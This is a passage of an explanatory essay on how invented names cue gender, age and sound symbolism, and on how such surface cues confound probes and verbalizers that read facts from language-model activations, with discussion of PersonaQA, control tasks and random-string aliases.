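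score(name) = mean cos(name, f) − mean cos(name, m),

where f runs over words such as "woman", "girl" and "she", m runs over words such as "man", "boy" and "he", and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means that the name lies closer to the female words. The age score works the same way, with "elderly" and "grandmother" at one end and "youth" and "baby" at the other. Nobody's ratings go into either score.

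The method worked for all three types of name, including made-up ones. So did a second approach, in which Joosse and colleagues trained a predictor on some of the ratings. Both predicted ratings much better than single letters or features of pronunciation did. People's expectations about a name therefore seem to depend less on its individual sounds than on the words in which its letter sequences usually occur.

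This is only indirect evidence about language models. It shows that ordinary English text contains enough information to predict what people expect of a made-up name. But fastText uses every overlapping letter sequence in the name, while a language model usually receives the name split in only one way, such as the three pieces of "Gmork", and may miss resemblances that cross the boundaries between pieces.

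### Faces drawn from names

Bragoni and Cassani tested larger models by having them draw the characters. They took 179 of the names and generated 20 images per name with each of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP, for a total of 7,160 images. Both generators use CLIP to process the name. Three existing face classifiers labelled each image as male or female, and three more labelled it as under or over 30.

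Bragoni and Cassani used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the classifiers agreed. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

| Attribute and image generator | Made-up names | Real names | Talking names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Stable Diffusion | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Gender, VQGAN+CLIP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
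| Age, Stable Diffusion | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Age, VQGAN+CLIP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The classifiers agreed on gender most often for real names, less often for made-up names, and least often for talking names such as "Bolt" and "Blackberry", probably because talking names bring to mind objects, which have no gender. They agreed on age almost as often for made-up names as for real ones, though less often than on gender for both.

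A high kappa shows that the faces had a recognisable gender, but not that the names influenced it. If a generator ignored the name and drew an obvious man half the time and an obvious woman the other half, the classifiers would agree about nearly every image and kappa would be close to 1. Finding out whether the name had an effect requires comparing the faces generated from different names.

Bragoni and Cassani compared the images generated from each name with ratings that people had given to the name alone. They averaged the probability that a classifier gave to "female" or "old" over each name's 20 images, then tested whether this average helped to predict the ratings after accounting for the type of name and its fastText score. It did in all 12 combinations of attribute, generator and classifier. People rated names that produced more female faces as more suitable for women.

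With the images included, the statistical models explained 72% to 79% of the variation in gender ratings but only 22% to 40% of the variation in age ratings. The text score accounted for most of the explained variation in gender, while the images from Stable Diffusion predicted age better than the text did. Bragoni and Cassani found no sign that ratings were harder to predict for made-up names, but with only about 60 names of each type, they could have missed a moderate difference.

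Gender is the best supported of these expectations, and it also appears in the pronouns language models choose for unfamiliar names. Age has weaker support. Good and evil have the least support in larger models, because Bragoni and Cassani didn't test that distinction.

### Sensory associations

All of these names came from people writing stories. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) used a program to generate words. They started with a published dataset in which 3,500 people rated how strongly almost 40,000 English words involve six senses and five parts of the body. One of the senses is interoception, the feeling of what goes on inside one's own body, including emotion. They then trained a small neural network to predict these ratings from the vector that BERT, an older language model, computes for each word in isolation.

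They then used a program called Wuggy to generate pronounceable nonce words, up to ten for each of about 64,000 real ones. They threw out any that shared a stem with a dictionary word, sounded the same as one, or differed from one by a single letter. From the rest, they chose the 12 with the highest predicted rating for each sense or body part. "Crilollering", for example, had the highest possible predicted rating for hearing.

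Next, 281 students saw seven nonce words at a time and picked the three that best fitted a given sense or body part. Three of the seven were words the network had rated highly for it. Someone choosing at random would pick each word 42.9% of the time. For 6 of the 11 categories, the students picked a word more often when the network had given it a higher rating. The correlation was 0.73 for interoception, 0.69 for hearing, and between 0.43 and 0.57 for the torso, sight, taste, and the hand and arm. It was not significant for smell, touch, the head, the mouth, or the foot and leg. The result for the hand and arm would not remain significant after correcting for 11 tests, but those for hearing and interoception easily would.

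BERT's vectors for unfamiliar strings therefore hold some of the same associations that people have, but the cause may often be an affix. Gupta and colleagues excluded words that shared a stem with a real word but did not exclude words that shared an ending. One of their examples for interoception is "caeduseousness". English uses "-ness" to make nouns such as "sadness" and "loneliness", so a student could guess from the ending alone that caeduseousness is something one feels. Gupta and colleagues also looked for the letter groups that made students choose a word for interoception, and found that one was "tion", another common ending of abstract nouns.

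Comparing "caeduseousness" with "caeduseous" and "caeduseously" would help separate the two explanations. If the association disappears without "-ness", the affix is responsible.

### Sound symbolism in models

People match some speech sounds with qualities such as roundness or size, a tendency that linguists call sound symbolism. In the best-known example, most people call a rounded shape "bouba" and a spiky one "kiki". Two recent studies of models that accept speech as well as text seem to have reached different conclusions about whether these models do the same.

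*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do, at least in part. The researchers built 2,930 two-syllable pseudowords from 15 consonants and 4 vowels and gave them to four models as ordinary spelling, phonetic symbols and synthetic speech. The models had to choose between two opposites, such as sharp and round or happy and sad. Their average score across the three kinds of input was above the 0.50 baseline for 13 of the 19 pairs (68.4%).

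Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, played eight models recordings of a woman reading 536 pseudowords, asked them to rate how rounded and how pointed each one sounded, and compared the answers with ratings from people who had heard the words. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached a correlation of 0.470, against a ceiling of 0.843 set by how closely people's average ratings agree with each other. Three models showed no significant correlation. People's ratings depended most on spectral tilt, which is how quickly a sound's energy falls off from low to high frequencies. None of the models' ratings followed it closely.

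Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group measured. Jeong and colleagues calculated the correct answers for their 2,930 words by taking earlier estimates of how much each type of sound contributes to each quality and averaging them over the four sounds in a word. They didn't ask people to rate the words, and they removed every case in which the average was close to neutral. The models therefore only had to choose a side for words that leaned clearly one way, while Tsai and colleagues required them to put all 536 words in roughly the order that people would.

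A score above 0.50 can also be a weak result. Jeong and colleagues tested several models on sharp and round, the pair closest to bouba and kiki. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 0.73 on phonetic symbols but only 0.54 on spelling and 0.58 on speech. The speech score is barely above the 0.50 baseline, which fits what Tsai and colleagues found. The higher score on phonetic symbols may come partly from training text, since linguists have used those symbols to write a good deal about which sounds seem sharp.

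Jeong and colleagues also tested ten graduate students, who heard a sample that mixed the pseudowords with real words like "boom". The students scored only 0.58 on sharp and round, and below 0.50 on two other pairs. The highest correlation between a model and the students was 0.579. This measures whether the model did well on the same pairs of opposites as the students, so it can't be compared with the 0.470, which measures whether a model and people agree about individual words. Jeong and colleagues describe the models as "still far from human-like".

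Tsai and colleagues criticise the earlier work for relying mostly on labels produced by language models, but this is true only of its real words, which four models labelled from dictionary definitions. The labels for its pseudowords were calculated from human ratings, using a formula that assumes each sound contributes separately.

They also show that a model can easily appear to have sound symbolism. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded in 90% of trials, much as people do, but it also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched both words to the right shapes every time, yet its ratings of the 536 less famous words correlated with people's at only 0.392. Tsai and colleagues suspect that it recognised "bouba" and "kiki" from its training. An experimenter who wants to know what a new name suggests should therefore avoid the famous examples.

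Experiments with written names involve no audio, so a model's failure to follow spectral tilt matters little there, and the results for spelling are more relevant. Given spelled pseudowords, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 0.62 on masculine and feminine and 0.70 on happy and sad, but 0.49 on dangerous and safe. Good and bad could not be tested because the formula rated all 2,930 words as close to neutral. If sounds alone convey so little about good and bad, the people who rated villains' names as evil were probably responding to the names' resemblance to real words.

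### Names that authors chose

Novelists choose names for effect. One who needs a name for a wolf-like monster might reject softer-sounding names before settling on Gmork. If people and models can guess a character's nature from such a name, the result may reflect the novelist's skill, and an arbitrary invented name could suggest much less. The idea that novelists choose names this way is not new. In *Unravelling Names of Fictional Characters*, Papantoniou and Konstantopoulos (2016) tried to predict from a name alone whether a character was a "good guy" or a "bad guy".

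Bragoni and Cassani also consider whether people or models might have recognised the characters. People who recognised a character would have rated its name very similarly, but ratings of made-up names agreed only moderately. CLIP's tokenizer split made-up names into 2.18 pieces on average and real names into 1.28, although both were about six letters long, which suggests that most of the made-up names were rare. Seven made-up names were single tokens, and excluding them gave comparable results. Bragoni and Cassani acknowledge that they can't rule out that CLIP recognised the characters, because its training data is not public. The evidence from fastText is stronger, because the made-up names did not occur in its training text and its scores still predicted the ratings.

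The objection about authors remains. Even if no reader has seen a name before, its author may have picked it from many candidates because it sounded evil. Joosse and colleagues found that authors and raters agreed, as one would expect if authors choose names this way.

Words from outside fiction are a better test. The 536 pseudowords that Tsai and colleagues used came from an experiment on sound, and people's average ratings of them were very consistent. This suggests that strings no novelist chose can suggest a shape, but it doesn't show that they can suggest an age or a character. The other sets have a selection problem, because Gupta and colleagues kept only the words with the most extreme predictions out of several hundred thousand candidates, and Jeong and colleagues dropped the neutral cases. The proportion they dropped gives a rough idea of how often an unselected string leans one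 way. By their formula, 52% of the pseudowords were clearly masculine or feminine, 18% were clearly dangerous or safe, and none were clearly good or bad.

The objection therefore casts doubt on how large the effects in the fiction studies are, but not on whether they exist. A researcher who invents villains' names by hand knows what each character is like when she picks the name, just as a novelist does, so the fiction results are a fair guide for her experiment. They probably overestimate the effect for names that a program generates without any screening.

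To measure how much fiction writers' choice of names contributes to the effect on age, someone could generate a few hundred names with Wuggy and put all of them through Bragoni and Cassani's procedure. If each of these unscreened names produced a similar mix of old and young faces, while the names from fiction did not, most of the effect would be due to the writers' choices.

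## How surface signals enter a probe's result

Suppose an experimenter invents 200 people, makes each one a nurse or a pilot, and trains a language model on their biographies. She then trains a probe on the activations for 160 of the names and tests it on the other 40. It gets 80% of them right, and she concludes that the model has learned people's jobs. Her argument has three premises:

1. The probe predicts the jobs of the 40 held-out people better than chance.
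2. It could do that only if the activations held information about jobs.
3. The activations could hold information about jobs only if the model had learned it from the biographies.

All three sound reasonable, but each can be false.

Whether 80% accuracy beats chance depends on how chance is defined. If 80% of the held-out people were nurses, a probe that always answered "nurse" would score 80% without using the activations. Equal numbers of nurses and pilots would prevent this, but when spelling correlates with job, a rule based on spelling could still beat 50%, so 50% is the wrong baseline.

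A probe can predict jobs from activations that hold no information about jobs, because it can learn the link between name and job from its labels. Suppose the activations reveal only how a name ends. If most of the nurses among the 160 training names have names ending in "a", the probe can learn that a final "a" means "nurse" and apply this to the 40 held-out names. Testing on held-out names doesn't prevent this, because they can end in "a" too.

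Finally, the model may have predicted the job before it read any biography. A model that writes "she" after an unfamiliar name like Pelcra may also predict that Pelcra is a nurse. In that case the activations do hold information about jobs, but it came from the name.

### How much the ending gives away

Information theory can separate what the spelling reveals from what the activation adds. Let A be the attribute (here the job), H the activation, and F the surface features that names share, such as the last letter or the number of tokens. The mutual information I(A;F) is the average number of bits by which knowing F reduces uncertainty about A. I(A;H|F) is the further reduction from the activation once F is known. Together they make up everything that the activation and the surface features reveal about the job:

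I(A;H,F) = I(A;F) + I(A;H|F).

I(A;F) is the term for the surface prior. It depends only on which names the experimenter gave to which people, so she can calculate it before running a model. It also limits how much any expectation based on the names' surface features can contribute to the probe's result. Evidence that the model learned something has to come from I(A;H|F).

The probe receives only H, but F can still affect its result. If the ending can be recovered from the activation, F adds no information beyond H, so the whole sum is available to the probe.

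F must include only features that several names share. Each name on the list belongs to one person with one job, so the complete string determines the job. If F were the complete string, it would contain all the information about the job, and I(A;H|F) would be zero no matter what the model had learned. A probe can't use a complete name that wasn't in its training data, so only shared features matter.

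Suppose the experimenter's 200 people divide like this:

| | Nurses | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Names ending in a | 80 | 20 |
| Other names | 20 | 80 |

A rule that answers "nurse" for a final a and "pilot" otherwise is right for 160 of the 200. It will also be right for about 80% of new names, provided the experimenter chooses them in the same way. To convert this into bits, write the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p as

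u(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before anyone looks at the name, nurse and pilot are equally likely, and u(0.5) is 1 bit. Once the ending is known, one job has a probability of 0.8, and u(0.8) is 0.72 bits. The ending therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the job. I(A;H|F) can be at most the remaining 0.72 bits, and would reach that value only if the activations identified every person's job.

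The ending alone would produce exactly the 80% that the experimenter found. The model may therefore have learned nothing about anyone, or it may have learned all 200 jobs and the probe failed to read them.

A higher score would be more informative. A probe that is right 90% of the time about equally common jobs needs at least 1 − u(0.9) = 0.53 bits of information about the job, so at least 0.25 bits must come from something other than the ending. But 90% of 40 names is 36, and a rule that has an 80% chance of being right on each name would get 36 or more right by luck about 8% of the time.

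A researcher would learn more from comparing people whose names end the same way. If the probe uses only the ending, it will give Mirena the nurse and Tolvera the pilot the same probability of being a nurse. If it consistently gives nurses whose names end in "a" a higher probability than pilots whose names do, the activations contain information beyond the ending.

That "something" could still be spelling, for example if the nurses' names are also longer and F doesn't include length. The split can also understate what the model learned. Suppose the model learned from a biography that Mirena is a nurse. The name's ending already suggests part of that information, and the formula counts that part under I(A;F). A large I(A;F) therefore makes a result hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing.

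### Three routes into the result

A surface signal can reach a read-out by three routes, which differ in where the association between the name and the attribute is stored.

- It can be in the model under study. The model expects people with names like Mirena to be women, or nurses, and the activation carries that expectation. A probe trained on real nurses and pilots could pick it up too, without labels for any of the invented people.
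- It can be in the probe. Imagine that the nurses' names end in k and the pilots' in p, an association that no model is likely to have met. The activation reveals the last token, and the probe learns from its labels which ending goes with which job.
- It can be in the verbalizer. The activation lets the verbalizer work out what the name is, and it then answers from what it already associates with such names.

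The three can operate together, and they need different checks. Giving the probe meaningless endings removes the model's expectation, but the probe can still learn the endings. Using a verbalizer with no labels for the invented people prevents this, but it adds a second language model with its own expectations.

### PersonaQA in its three versions

PersonaQA is the most thorough test of the verbalizer's contribution. Li and colleagues made three versions with 72 personas each. In the original, the attributes fit the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and follows cricket. In the shuffled version, he keeps his name but comes from France, likes Argentine barbecue and skis. The fantasy version uses invented names and attributes, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

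For each version, they had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews per persona, about 36,000 texts in all, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on them. They then gave this target model the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", recorded its activations, and asked a verbalizer to complete a sentence about him that began "The country of origin for". They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

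The table compares the accuracy of Patchscopes, Latent Interpretation Tuning and text-only prompting on the original and shuffled versions. In text-only prompting, a model that was not trained on the personas receives the same words but no activations.

| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
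| Original, Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original, Latent Interpretation Tuning | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled, text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled, Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled, Latent Interpretation Tuning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On the original version, the trained verbalizer names the right country twice as often as text-only prompting does (0.72 against 0.36). On the shuffled version, its score falls to 0.03, even though the target model had trained on the shuffled facts. If the verbalizer had been reading what the target model had learned, shuffling should have made little difference. The drop is therefore evidence against crediting its advantage on the original version to the activations.

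Text-only prompting was a poor measure of what can be guessed from a name. Li and colleagues point out that its answers tend to be longer and may not reach the country within 20 tokens, while Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer to answer briefly. The problem was worse with Ministral, another 8B model, where the trained verbalizer scored 1.00 on country and text-only prompting scored 0.03 because most of its replies were refusals or chat. From those two scores alone, an experimenter would have attributed nearly all of the verbalizer's accuracy to the activations. After shuffling, the verbalizer scored 0.01.

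Patchscopes seems to keep some signal for sport and board games after shuffling, but it gets 32 attempts at each question. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any output was correct. If each attempt had a 1% chance of naming the right game, and the attempts were independent, the score would be 1 − 0.99³² = 0.28, about what Patchscopes achieved. When they gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it scored 0.19 on both. They suspect that even this score is too low, again because the model's answers are long.

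They also scored the shuffled personas against the original answers. With activations from the model that had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, the trained verbalizer gave the original country, Pakistan in his case, 94% of the time. Oddly, this is higher than the 72% for the model that had learned the original facts. The two runs may have used different versions of Llama, so the gap may not mean much, but the 94% leaves little doubt that the answers follow the names.

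### The names or the verbalizer

Shuffling alone can't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the verbalizer relies on its own knowledge. The target model is also a Llama, and it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before it read that he was French. Its activations may still carry that association, and a verbalizer that faithfully reported it would also answer "Pakistan". The association could therefore be in the target model, the verbalizer, or both.

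It is possible to recover the name from activations. Li and colleagues gave a language model only the text they had reconstructed from the activations and asked for the persona's country. Accuracy was 0.36 when they used activations from every token, the same as when they prompted with the real text, and 0.13 when they used the activation of one token. A reconstruction from a single activation often has the right structure but the wrong names. In one case, "Percy Snow and Eric Snow" came back as "Michael Swan and Joe Swan". A verbalizer that recovers only a similar name could still guess a country or a gender from it.

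To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer facts that the target model lacked. They trained the verbalizer on a larger fantasy set they had made, with 200 personas and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target model was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people or their countries, so its activations couldn't contain the answers. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have scored zero.

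It didn't. The table compares this test with one in which the target model had learned all 200 personas, while the verbalizer had learned 160 of them and was asked about the other 40. The last column gives a linear probe's scores on the same 40.

| Attribute | Patchscopes, target model untrained | Patchscopes, target model trained | Latent Interpretation Tuning, target model untrained | Latent Interpretation Tuning, target model trained | Linear probe |
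|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Music | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Latent Interpretation Tuning averaged 0.27 across the six attributes when the target model had learned nothing about the people, and 0.24 when it had learned about all of them. Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and 0.35. The comparison is loose because the verbalizer had learned about the people in one test but not in the other. Still, nobody could tell from scores this close whether the target model had learned anything.

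Not every score above zero shows that the verbalizer recognised the names. Once it has learned that there are only ten countries, it can pick any of them and be right about one time in ten, so its 0.12 for country is close to what guessing would produce. Patchscopes has 32 attempts at such a guess. The 0.45 for food is stronger evidence of recognition, unless one dish was very common.

In the smaller fantasy set, where only the target model had learned the personas, every method scored zero on every attribute. The target model could complete a sentence about a persona's country with an accuracy of 0.86, so it didn't cause the zeros. But the word "Veloria" had never appeared in the verbalizer's training data, so the verbalizer could hardly have produced it. These zeros, like those of text-only prompting, therefore don't show that the names are neutral. A better test would use invented names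 with real countries as the answers.

### Later verbalizers

Newer verbalizers have recovered some shuffled facts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of varied tasks, such as answering questions about a chatbot's instructions and predicting the text before or after an activation. They tested them on the shuffled version of PersonaQA to avoid rewarding guesses based on names. The original dataset was not public, so they rebuilt it with 100 personas. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

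These gains are harder to attribute to what the names suggest, because shuffling broke the link between names and attributes. Some of the improvement could still come from better guessing. A trained verbalizer answers in the right form, and it may favour common answers such as football. Running the same verbalizer on the target model before it learned about the personas would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing.

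Karvonen and colleagues' 14% is not comparable to the 25% they cite for context from Li and colleagues' linear probes. The 25% comes from a set with at most ten answers per attribute, where guessing is easy. Most answers in the rebuilt set occur only three to five times among 100 personas, which was too few to train a linear probe.

There is also evidence that these verbalizers often follow the text more than the target model's state. In a LessWrong post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They collected 54 phrases from its reasoning that fit either kind of problem, such as "That means we only need to". The tokens were identical in both conditions, but the model's state should have differed because it lacked information in one of them. The verbalizer gave the same verdict in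 both conditions for 53 of the 54 phrases.

The same post describes a test on topics that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The verbalizer was a fine-tuned Qwen, so it already contained the facts it was supposed to find in the target model. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well on most prompts. Verbalizers do sometimes use more than the text, though. When the researchers pushed the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the verbalizer detected the change before a reader of the output could.

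The equivalent of the maths test for invented names would teach one copy of the model that a name belongs to a nurse and another copy that the same name belongs to a pilot. If a verbalizer gives the same job for both copies, its answer is coming from the name.

### The linear probe and chance

A probe has no earlier knowledge of names, so the linear probe in the table might seem safer than the verbalizers. Its accuracy averages 0.25 over the six attributes. Whether that is good depends on how often the most common answer occurs. If the answers to a question have shares p₁, p₂ and so on among the personas, a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the most common one will score, on average,

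chance = max(p₁, p₂, …).

Li and colleagues report how many answers each attribute had but not how common each answer was. With at most ten answers, the most common one must make up at least 10% of cases, so chance is at least 0.10 and could be much higher. If 30% of the personas had the same favourite drink, always guessing that drink would match the probe's 0.30.

The score for country is weak even against the most favourable baseline, 0.10. With 40 test names, 0.18 means 7 correct answers, where guessing would average 4 and reach 7 or more about 10% of the time. Music and board games, with 8 correct answers each, are borderline. The scores for food (15 correct), drink (12) and sport (10) are too high to be luck if the ten answers are equally common, but could be luck if some answers are more common than others.

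The probe's low accuracy on country is due more to the target model than to the probe. When asked directly, the model recalled the right country only 20% of the time, so a probe had little to find. The model recalled 97% of the sports and 91% of the foods, but the activation that Li and colleagues used, taken from layer 15 at the last token of "My name is" followed by the name, evidently gave the probe access to only part of this information. Low probe accuracy therefore can't show that a model failed to learn something.

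A score above chance also would not prove that it learned something. Some of the fantasy personas share parts of their names, such as Thexyx Lexum and Thexyx Wyryx. Li and colleagues assigned the attributes arbitrarily, so name parts should be only weakly associated with attributes. But with ten equally common answers, each answer would apply to only about 16 of the 160 training names, so accidental patterns could still appear. A classifier that saw only the names would show how well those patterns predict the attributes.

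### What control tasks catch

A linear probe can memorise its training examples. Li and colleagues trained theirs on only 160 names, with 4,096 numbers in each activation. When there are more numbers than names, some set of weights will almost always fit any assignment of jobs to the names, even a random one. Li and colleagues limited this memorisation by penalising large weights and stopping the training after five iterations.

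John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure memorisation, as Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) describe in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. In an ordinary task, a probe might learn to tell nouns from verbs. In the control task, each word gets a fixed random tag, so "table" might always be a noun and "chair" always a verb. Since nothing about the words predicts the tags, the probe can do well only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

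This works because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. An experiment with held-out names has no such overlap. If the experimenter gave each of her 200 people a random job and retrained the probe, it would score about 50% on the 40 held-out names however much it had memorised. Holding out names already deals with memorisation, and the low score would not show whether the original probe relied on the names' endings.

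She could adapt the control by giving random labels to pieces instead of whole names. Every name that ends in the token "ra" might get label 1, and every name that ends in "k" label 0. A probe can then succeed on new names by recognising the last token. A high score would show that the probe can use information about shared pieces in the activations, but not that it did so when the labels were jobs. The control also can't detect an association the model already had between a name and a job, because the model has no such association with random labels.

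Li and colleagues note that shuffling the personas resembles a control task. But they trained the target model on the shuffled facts, so there was something true to find in it, whereas the random labels in a control task are given only to the probe.

### Random models, easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues asked whether facts can be "recovered" from a model that contains none. They studied BERT, which fills in a missing word, on a benchmark of simple facts such as Dante's birthplace. Several methods search for the prompt that makes BERT give the most correct answers on a training set, then test that prompt on other facts. The prompt acts as a probe because it is fitted to some people's birthplaces and is supposed to show which other birthplaces BERT has stored.

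The usual assumption was that learning where Dante was born says nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues checked this with two simple classifiers that didn't involve BERT at all. One always gave the most common answer for that type of fact and was right 17.3% of the time. The other was a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of an answer o from the tokens w₁ to wₙ in a name:

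P(o | w₁, …, wₙ) ∝ P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × … × P(wₙ | o).

It got 24.6% right overall, but 62.0% on questions about which company makes a product, where always giving the most common answer got 8.9%. It had learned, for example, that a product with "BMW" in its name comes from BMW. On questions about what an organisation belongs to, it got 59.6%, partly by answering FIFA for any organisation with "football" in its name.

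This generalizes the nurse-and-pilot rule, and it's easy to run on a list of invented names before using any model. Its score is a better baseline than chance.

Zhong and colleagues then searched for prompts using two versions of BERT that could not know any facts, one with all its parameters replaced by random values and one with only its token vectors replaced. Their own method, OptiPrompt, tunes vectors instead of searching for real words. It found prompts that gave some correct answers with both versions, mostly but not entirely by repeating the most common answer. An older method, AutoPrompt, also got some answers right with random token vectors, but none when every parameter was random. Training the randomised BERT itself on the facts did better than either method, so the prompts had not exploited all the patterns in the data.

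They used these results to divide the benchmark into easy facts, which Naive Bayes or either of the trained random models got right, and hard facts, which none of them got right. About 31% of the 34,039 facts were easy. The table gives the real BERT's accuracy on each part.

| Facts | Handwritten prompts | LPAQA (mined and paraphrased text) | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
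| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of what it added could have come from its training set. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Some of its improvement on hard facts probably comes from real knowledge that other prompts failed to bring out, such as where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked.

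Handwritten prompts use no training facts, but they also did better on the easy part. Some easy answers are common words that BERT would predict anyway. Others follow from BERT's associations with names. Poerner and colleagues, whom Zhong and colleagues cite, found that BERT tends to give Rome as the birthplace of people with Italian-sounding names. When they removed questions with helpful names from the benchmark, the handwritten prompts' score dropped from 31.1% to 21.8%. Researchers can expose this problem by probing the target model before it reads the biographies. They can't use a random model for this because it has no associations with Italian names.

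A probe's score on a random model may understate how much a probe can learn from spelling in a trained model. A random model gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so the probe can learn that names ending in "ra" belong to nurses. But it can't tell that "ra" and "na" end in the same letter, because their vectors are unrelated. In a trained model, token vectors contain information about letters. If the nurses' names end in many different tokens that all finish in "a", a probe could score 80% on the trained model and close to 50% on the random one, even if the trained model hasn't learned any of the jobs.

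Dividing the names into easy and hard avoids this problem, provided the experimenter knows which feature to use. In her case the hard names are the pilots whose names end in a and the nurses whose names don't. A probe that uses only the ending gets all of them wrong. Zhong and colleagues caution that a hard fact may still be predictable, because "hard" means only that their three models failed to predict it. Likewise, a name that a rule about endings gets wrong may be predictable from another feature. Only one in five of her names is hard, so a test set of 40 contains about eight, and she would need 200 held-out names to have 40 hard ones.

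## Random strings in place of names

An experimenter can try to list every feature of her invented names that might reveal a job, but she may miss one. She can instead replace each name with a random string of letters. If Mirena becomes "sjdhf", the model has no other people with that name to draw on, and the name's ending isn't usually associated with women or nurses.

Using random strings avoids known names, familiar endings and most meaning, but a probe can still learn to recognise the strings' letters or tokens. A string may also resemble a real word by accident. A string like "sjdhf" looks more like a password than a name, so a model may not process it as it would a name.

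The experimenter also has to assign the strings at random. If she gave random five-letter strings to the nurses and random six-letter ones to the pilots, a probe could still get every job right from the length. Random assignment leaves only accidental links between spelling and job, which matter less as the number of names grows. Among 200 strings, about 8 will end in "a", and there is a 29% chance that at least six of those eight people have the same job. Among 16,000 strings, about 615 will end in "a", and a split that uneven would practically never happen.

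### Sixteen thousand aliases

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, used random strings to test whether a model's activations reveal when it learned something. They took 16,000 famous people from a historical database and gave each one a unique alias, such as `<|sjdhf|>`. The aliases kept the model from using what it already knew about people such as Cleopatra. The training data had four questions and answers per person, on topics such as gender, date of birth, occupation and nationality.

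They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They made five passes through each group's data before starting the next group. Then they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the model's activations.

They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. The same thing happened in four separate runs with different aliases, and the four lines were roughly parallel.

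Group averages can differ even when most individuals overlap, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell two groups apart. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases in the two groups and tested it on the rest. For the first and last groups, accuracy was above 90% on over 1,000 held-out aliases, which luck can't explain. Groups closer together in the training order were harder to distinguish.

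The signal mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. When the researchers trained on an earlier group again, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Tripling the training on a group also moved its average in that direction. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together lowered the probe's accuracy only to about 63%. Most of the signal also remained after the researchers matched the groups on activation size, the model's confidence, and other statistics, and they don't know what produces it.

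If an experimenter fine-tunes a model on biographies of invented people, with all the nurses first and all the pilots afterwards, a probe could separate the jobs just by how recently the model trained on each group. Using random strings as names wouldn't prevent this, but mixing the biographies from the start would.

### Probing before fine-tuning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran three checks in which the probe ought to fail. Its accuracy was 50% in each.

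In one check, the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. A score above 50% would have pointed to a mistake in the procedure, such as the same alias appearing in both the training and test sets. Like random job labels, shuffled labels can't reveal a link between spelling and group.

In another, they fine-tuned the model on all six groups mixed together from the start. It learned the same facts about the same aliases, but no group came first. If one group had contained many more Romans or women than another, the probe could have used what the model had learned about them and would have scored above 50% here too.

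The remaining check used activations from the original model, before any fine-tuning. This is the most direct test for a surface prior because it removes the learning but keeps the same strings, groups and labels. If a probe beats chance here, it must be using the spelling, the tokens or the model's existing associations with such strings.

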